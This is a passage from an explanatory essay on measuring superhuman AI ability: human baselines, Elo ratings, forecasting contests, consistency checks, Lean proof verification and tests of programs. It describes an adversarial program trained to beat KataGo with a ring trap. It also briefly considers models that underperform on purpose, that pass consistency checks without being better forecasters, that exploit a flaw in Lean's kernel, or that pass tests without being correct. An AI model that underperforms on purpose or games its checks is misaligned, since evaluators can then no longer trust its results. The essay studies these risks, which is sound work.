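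On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only part of the test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the programs answered 3,245 questions and the people answered 100. The people scored 89.0%, and the best of the leading programs scored 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance could explain the 3.4-point lead.

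The tasks also differed in how they combined people's answers. Most used a majority vote, but one averaged people's individual scores. This choice can change the human score by more than the difference between a person and a model. If five people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would beat their average score but lose to their majority vote.

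Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the lowest rate contributed to a large gap between people and programs, since poorly paid people have little reason to be careful. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by paying anyone more.

Errors in the key lowered the human scores as well. One question asked what affects a moving object's change in motion, and the key counted "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful person will treat the two answers alike and get one wrong, while a program may have learned a quirk of the data that predicts the key. In an earlier study that Declerck and colleagues cite, researchers kept only questions on which five people all agreed. People's results improved relative to the programs' by more than 3 points on average, and on some tasks the programs did worse than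 they had on the full test. This suggests part of the programs' original score came from matching doubtful keys.

The conditions under which people take a test can also decide whether they or the models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of questions about images. Fifty-two of the reports gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for human participants. The researchers then ran an experiment with 960 questions from ten of the tests. Each participant answered questions under several conditions. In one, they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked.

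People were right 66.9% of the time after the brief glimpse and 81.0% of the time when they saw the question first and had no time limit. Of the 20 models that took the same test, 13 beat the first score but only six beat the second. Someone could therefore have reported that most of these models were superhuman or that most were not, depending on the conditions under which people took the test, which test-makers almost never publish.

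Even in the better conditions, people scored below their ability. On one test of small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, but participants who could take their time scored only 60.6%, even though Kang and colleagues had reduced each question to two options. Participants saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see. People, like models, can perform below their ability, so a human baseline can greatly understate what people can do.

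Some recent tests set the human baseline more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, used 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many of them recently at leading AI companies and universities. The organisers paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline.

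The *TasteVal* baseline uses the best human attempt at each task. This avoids the problem of careless participants, but it sets a standard that no single expert might meet across all the tasks. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above. A model that falls just short of the baseline could therefore still be better than most of the experts who took part. A model that beats it on a single task has beaten the best human attempt at that task, but perhaps only two or three people tried it.

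Whether the average or the best human attempt is the correct baseline depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to hand over routine work may care about the typical worker, while testing whether a model can do things that no person can requires the best people available. Reports can at least state which baseline they used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why.

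A well-run human baseline can still mislead if the people who take the test make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. In the earlier example of a test with 60 wrong keys, suppose a group of experts correctly answers 880 of the 940 sound questions and repeats 50 of the key's mistakes. The experts score 930, but at most 890 of their answers are correct. A model that correctly answers 920 of the sound questions and all 60 of the others scores 920, although 980 of its answers are correct. The model would rank just below the experts despite making at most a fifth as many mistakes.

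## Scoring by results and by logical consistency

An answer key is limited by what its writers know, but two other ways of scoring don't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. One is to wait for a result, such as who wins a game or whether a predicted event happens. The other is to ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers could all be true together.

### Rating players against each other

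Chess programs long ago became too strong for grandmasters to grade their moves, but every game still has a result. The Elo system turns results into ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points predicts 0.76, and a lead of 400 predicts 0.91. After each game the ratings move towards the result:

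new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score),

where *K* is a constant, such as 10, that sets how fast ratings change.

Suppose one engine is 1,000 rating points stronger than the best human player and another is 1,200 points stronger. The formula predicts scores of 99.7% and 99.9% against that player. Over 1,000 games each, the engines would score about 997 and 999 points, so a few lucky draws could reverse their order. Testers therefore rate engines against one another. If these two played each other, the stronger one should score 76%, and a match of 100 games would usually show which it is.

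Elo ratings measure only relative strength. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any predicted result, and a rating doesn't show how close an engine is to perfect play. The system also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, so a player who beats a strong opponent should beat a weak one more easily.

Most work has no opponent, so results can reach a ceiling and stop being informative. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. Because they have to obey the speed limit, nobody finds out whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. When the accident rate is close to zero, we can't tell from it whether a car is slightly better than people or far better.

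### Forecasting contests

Forecasting leaves more room for superhuman performance, because nobody can predict world events perfectly. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, during the summer contest, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 more than the leading person, and bots held five of the top ten places. A system from Preseen, a forecasting company that de Neufville has worked with, had come third in the spring contest.

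Ranks in this contest can be misleading because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring contest, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half of that group.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

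The summer result is a tie, but scores vary so much between questions that a modest difference between the two sides could go undetected. The result also depends on how the teams are chosen. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) came to a similar conclusion on a different test, which compares AI models with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). But some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, and the forecasters could see that price. *The copier line*, a critique of the test, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably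 beat it. A program could therefore score well on these questions by copying the market price.

Results also take time to arrive. In the spring comparison, bots began forecasting on 7 January 2026, and Metaculus scored 297 questions about events up to May. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the full analysis, came out on 2 September. The summer questions ran from May to August, and the results appeared on 1 December. Each set of results therefore describes models from several months earlier. A forecast about 2035 could not be scored for years, and by then the decisions that depended on it would already have been made.

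### Go programs with a blind spot

Go seems ideal for scoring by results because games are short and the winner is clear. AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. It received +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, and no person graded its moves. It learned to predict the result from any position and to choose the moves that its own search of possible continuations had favoured.

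KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned in a similar way and plays far better than any person in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player, but in training it could look up how KataGo would respond to any position. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players.

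The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More computing time per move helped only partly. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

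People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs the same way.

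The attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which implies a lead of about 600 points under the Elo formula. But KataGo is far stronger than amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No set of ratings can fit all three facts, because each player would have to rank above the next in a circle. A rating can therefore predict a program's results against ordinary opponents and be badly wrong about an opponent looking for the program's weaknesses.

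KataGo is superhuman against people who play normal Go, but not against people who know the trick. This has led some people to make the claim in the title of a LessWrong essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, but that claim goes too far.

### Attempts to fix the flaw

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of this remedy and two others, and trained new attackers against each one.

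| Remedy | Positions the program searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More training on such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The remedies had some effect, but none stopped an attacker trained specifically to beat the improved program. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already trained against. Another new attacker won 81% of games when this program searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. Defending against a known attack took little compute compared with finding a new one.

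A commenter on the LessWrong essay wondered whether KataGo had one or two bugs that extra training could remove, or so many errors that another exploit would always remain. The later results fall somewhere between. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, and people could hardly tell some of them apart, but the programs didn't transfer what they had learned from one variation to the next. One attack of a different kind induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a version that searched 512 positions per move.

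Changing the network didn't remove the flaw, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such rings, and so may never learn that it misjudges them.

### Misalignment or lack of robustness

Cotra did not consider Go an interesting alignment problem, because developers want the program to win and the training rewards exactly that. She allowed that a sufficiently large system might still develop problems under such training.

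KataGo's losses are better described as a lack of robustness, meaning that its skill fails in unusual situations. OpenAI's definition of misalignment requires that the model could have done better, and nothing indicates that KataGo recognised the danger and played badly anyway. Its confident predictions suggest that it misjudged the ring, and it kept losing even with enormous amounts of search, which normally produces its best play.

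An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues slightly complicates Cotra's point. When KataGo played without search, their first attacker beat it 99.9% of the time by tricking it into passing too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost under the computer rules it had been trained to use. Those rules gave it no credit for territory where the attacker had left a few hopeless stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, and KataGo would have won. So even in Go, the recorded result can differ from what people would call winning. The ring attack does not depend on this difference.

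The ring attack shows a more general limit of scoring by results. The measure was right, but KataGo had earned its reputation in games that didn't include the kind it would lose. People had used the program since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, they were the first to exploit the flaw.

### Rules that correct answers must obey

A game's result doesn't show which moves were mistakes, and a forecast about 2035 has no result yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a test for such cases. Even when people don't know the correct answers to a set of questions, they often know how those answers must be related. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that answers 50% and 40% has made an error, although the check doesn't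 show which answer is wrong.

In general, the method requires that people can verify how some questions are related, and that this relation constrains what the true answers can be. If the model's answers violate that constraint, at least one of them is wrong, even if the model knows much more than the person checking it.

#### Chess positions

The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than people. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules:

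- If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board must not change the rating.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, must not change it either.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it must not change that player's prospects.
- Playing the move that the engine itself recommends should leave the prospects almost unchanged, because the rating already assumes best play.

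| Rule | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, as expected of such a strong engine, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A beginner who couldn't analyse the position could still see that the two estimates were inconsistent.

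Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program designed to seek out failures found up to nine times as many of the worst ones as random sampling did, so the rates in the table depend partly on how the testers searched. Stockfish, another leading engine, also broke all four rules in some positions.

#### Forecasts

The second test used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which were not strong forecasters. The researchers wrote 380 questions and varied them to test four rules. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so a model can't predict that fewer people will have climbed Everest by 2036 than by 2032. The last rule follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the chances of two events:

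P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Both sides are ways of calculating the chance that A and B both happen. For each rule, the researchers scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Different wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
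| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

To measure the effect of randomness, the researchers asked exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with different wordings. GPT-4 improved on the first three rules but hardly at all on the last. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complex checks might keep exposing errors as models improve.

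The figures for the last rule are less alarming than they look, because its score is the square root of the difference between the two sides. Any difference above 0.04 counts as a strong violation (√0.04 = 0.2). For an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities has to miss 100% by more than 20 percentage points to count as strong. Because the rules are scored differently, the rates are useful for comparing the two models on the same rule, but not for judging which rule they broke most badly.

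#### Legal judgments

Bail decisions are hard to score by results because nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

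They also tested a smaller model trained to decide whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed its decision only when the model had been close to undecided. But when they reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, it found a violation in half of the cases where it had previously found none.

The legal rules are less certain than those for chess. Two wordings of a fact might differ in a way that matters to a lawyer, although the researchers checked the rewordings by hand. The rule about criminal records also depends on a view of how bail should work, but it is hard to see why an additional crime should help a suspect.

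### Later tests of forecasters

Consistency checks have since become more systematic. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts against ten rules and measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler who bets against both at those odds will profit whichever one wins. A model failed a check if the violation was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed between 18% and 66% of the checks, depending on the rule and the source of the questions.

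Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for the largest guaranteed profit across a whole set of forecasts at once. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate conversation. In one case a model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations:

- 40.00% that the return would be between −1 and 0
- 38.33% that it would be between 0 and 1
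- 81.67% that it would be between −1 and 1

The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 3.34 percentage points. A gambler who bets on the first two and against the third keeps the difference, because the payouts cancel whatever happens. If the total stake is one dollar, split equally among the three bets, the profit is about 1.1 cents. Making the forecasts consistent would likewise require changing at least one of them by 1.1 percentage points or more.

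By this measure, the average inconsistency ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used two easier consistency checks, and most models did very well on them. One was whether a model considered bitcoin less likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. Anyone reporting a good consistency score therefore needs to give the same details as for a claim of superhuman ability, including which rules the testers used and how they asked the questions.

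### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

If more consistent models were always more accurate, developers could rank forecasters without waiting for results. Andrews and Sarkar found some evidence of a link, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their 15 models. But the models' average inconsistency differed by a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

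Paleka and colleagues found that the link between consistency and accuracy depended heavily on which consistency rule they tested. Consistency on one rule about conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with accuracy on their two sets of questions. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where more consistent models tended to be less accurate. They tested only a small number of forecasters, and warned that part of any correlation arises because better models do better on both measures. These results can't establish that the link would hold for forecasters much better than people.

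Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question. Doing so would satisfy seven of their ten rules, which shows why some rules provide so little information. Two of the three rules it would break are the rules about conditional probabilities that tracked accuracy best. For example, if P has a 50% chance, and Q has a 50% chance given P, then the chance of both is 25%, but this forecaster would answer 50%.

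### Making forecasts consistent

Correcting an inconsistency guarantees some improvement, but only on average across the related questions. Suppose a model gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each. Whether or not the event happens, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Changing both answers to 50% lowers the total slightly, to 0.50, in either case. But if the event happens, the change makes the forecast for the event itself worse, raising its squared error from 0.16 to 0.25.

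Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers in roughly this way. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on the other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while violations on different wordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

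*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency from accuracy most clearly. The experiment started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web but often gave conflicting answers to related questions, and compared several ways of reconciling them.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations where probabilities should add up to 100% |
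|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile the answers | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten attempts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without that training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some violations in place. It used the forecaster's written reasoning as well as the probabilities, and without that reasoning its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. This suggests that most of the gain came from using the evidence better, and less from making the probabilities consistent.

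Training for accuracy may improve consistency more reliably than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model committed fewer consistency violations after developers rewarded it only for its forecasting results.

### Consistently wrong

One failed consistency check proves an error, but an answer can pass any number of checks and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These probabilities are absurd, but they are perfectly consistent, so no gambler could be sure of a profit by betting against them. A more plausible forecaster could be just as consistent and still overestimate the chance of every war or underestimate every medical risk.

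The checks also cover only the rules people have thought of. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass them could learn to satisfy those rules without becoming a better forecaster. A proof gives much stronger evidence, because each step must follow from the ones before it.

Consistency is not evidence that a model is performing as well as it can, either. Suppose a model could predict epidemics better than any person but always gave the forecasts that an average epidemiologist would give. If the epidemiologist's forecasts were consistent, the model's would be too. Comparing those forecasts with what later happened would show how accurate they were, but not that the model could have made better ones.

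## Proofs and programs: tasks where answers can be checked

Some answers are easy to check even when nobody knew how to find them. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which mathematicians had long sought, and credited it to three people and Claude. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. The rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + form one of order 4.

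A computer checks a grid of order 668 by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows in 668 places each. A laptop can do these roughly 149 million comparisons in about a second. Nobody could find the right grid by trying them all, because there are 2^446,224 possible grids, a number with more than 134,000 digits. But anyone can run the check, even without knowing how the team found the grid.

Some hard questions have no such check. A chess engine that picks a move as the best one available usually can't give a short proof that every other move is worse.

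### Problems nobody has solved

Manheim, who argued that people can't always measure superhuman ability, made an exception for mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built a test that relies on this exception. Models now do too well on traditional reasoning tests, which use short text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) proposes setting tasks that no expert can do, and points out that in several fields such tasks can still be easy to grade.

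The test is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems that started with 14 in early 2026 and grew to 50 in July. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians propose problems from their own research that people have tried and failed to solve, and that each problem has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. The contributors also rate how much a solution would matter, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". They estimate that between 2 and 100 mathematicians have seriously attempted each problem, depending on the problem, and that the person best suited to it would need from a week to ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving it. They generally warned that these time estimates might be no better than noise.

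One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check the symmetries of a given polynomial, but no known technique, including very large searches, could find one with this pattern. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. Since no program can try them all, the verifier runs the submitted method on large numbers for which nobody had a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the method works for every whole number.

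A verified solution supports a precise claim of superhuman ability because we can say which task was solved and which people had failed at it. But checking a solution doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Huang and colleagues solved the M23 problem in August 2026 with the help of AI, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and machine contributions. Epoch AI first recorded this as a human solution, and has since added a label for problems that people and AI solved together.

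Failures are harder to interpret. Epoch AI aimed for problems that their contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable, but a problem may still have no solution, or only one too large for the verifier to handle. A model may also fail without doing its best. In early trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but on the real problems they sometimes recognised that the question was open and gave up. The verifier's mark doesn't show whether a model can't solve a problem or could have solved it with a better prompt.

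The verifiers can be wrong too. In July Epoch AI dropped two problems, one about knots, after deciding that their verifiers wouldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough. Problems with simple checks also aren't typical of mathematics. They tend to ask for concrete objects and may not require building new theories, which is part of a mathematician's work. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI systems might be unusually good at this kind of problem.

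The collection doesn't produce a score for ranking models, because Epoch AI removes each problem once somebody has solved it, since later models could look up the answer. Optimisation tasks are better for ranking. If two systems try to speed up a program and both beat the best human version, they can still be ranked by how fast their versions run, provided the output stays correct.

Another way to compare models is to give them all the same problems and the same budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, did this with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, allowing $300 per problem and requiring each solution in a form a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems, and four other models solved none. The paper cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about the usual evidence for AI's mathematical ability: "Successes are announced and failures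 are not."

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI also reported how many problems it had tried, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number as about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because the problems and budgets were different.

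The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One referee who spent a week checking each manuscript by hand would need almost 14 years to check them all.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

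About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

### What Lean checks

No mathematician can personally verify every result they use, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a way round this problem. A check goes roughly like this:

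1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using definitions from a library. The main library, Mathlib, is one that human experts have checked carefully.
2. Lean expands the statement so that every symbol in it refers to an exact definition.
3. The person or system writes a proof as code, which Lean converts into elementary logical steps.
4. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, from theorems already proved, or from axioms (statements accepted without proof). If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.
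5. The user asks Lean to list the axioms behind the proof. Three are standard. Anything else on the list means that the proof has a gap or relies on an extra assumption.

One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is by definition 2 times a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*j* and 2*k*. Their sum is 2*j* + 2*k*. By a rule of arithmetic, this equals 2(*j* + *k*), which is also 2 times a whole number. If someone wrote 2(*j* − *k*) instead, the kernel would reject the step. It would also catch a sign error in a 200-page manuscript, provided the Lean proof covered that part of the argument.

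The person who runs the check doesn't have to follow the proof. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at it. He would not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. His own computer ran out of memory, but the code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it with Lean's kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

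Even then, the kernel has to be trusted, and it is software that can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw that would have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* records. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such a flaw, but a system trained to get its proofs accepted might exploit it. Epoch AI had cited the risk of exploitable bugs as one reason for writing its own verifiers instead of using Lean.

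### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

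A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a library's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number. Any even number *n* above 2 is the sum of 1 and *n* − 1, which are both odd, so Lean would accept a very short proof that is valid but doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

In OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena describes that corollary as impressive too. According to Xena, there was no reason to expect the remaining code to fail its tests, but in mid-November nobody had yet applied them systematically. A count of manuscripts "with Lean code"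 therefore overstates the number of main results that Lean has verified.

Some statements are easy for a person to check. OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where earlier mathematicians couldn't rule them out. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues think it would be hard to rig.

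The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. It lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system was able to prove it.

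This argument has some merit. If the code defined one group on the list wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But the argument doesn't rule out a mistake that made the list too broad, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Someone who understands the subject therefore still has to read the definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. A wrong definition in a shared library could also affect every theorem that uses it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is sympathetic to a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

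### Whether it matters, and whether anyone understands it

A valid proof may be uninteresting. Lean would accept a proof that a particular 50-digit number is even as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with Claude proved in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) calls today's leading systems superhuman at solving open problems, but says that measuring their effect on mathematics requires some notion of how important each problem is.

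For now, that notion comes from mathematicians, who sometimes change their minds. Epoch AI has dropped one problem because a solution wouldn't have been publishable on its own, and another because it later decided the problem wasn't notable enough.

A result can also be correct and important without its authors understanding it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own talks.

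Authors may still use AI, but they have to disclose it, put their names on the submission and let STOC post the paper publicly. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

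The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without the new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The total evidently exceeded their estimate even with a limit of five papers per author, though it might have been higher without the limit.

The videos should expose authors who can't explain their work at all. They test the organisers' main worry less well, because viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. An author may use AI to prepare the slides and could rehearse an explanation without being able to defend it.

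People who don't understand an AI's proof can still confirm that it is valid, but they have trouble measuring the AI's ability. They may not know whether its method would solve a harder problem, or whether a much simpler proof was available. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops on understanding major results by AI.

### Programs that pass their tests

Software developers check most programs by running them on examples. Suppose a program has to decide whether a year is a leap year, and its tests expect "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2024 and 2000. A program that answers "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong about 2100, which isn't a leap year. A program that only stores the three answers also passes.

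More tests help, but they can't cover everything. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Developers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, but tests can run every line and still miss a bug, as the tests for 2023 and 2024 do with the faulty leap-year program.

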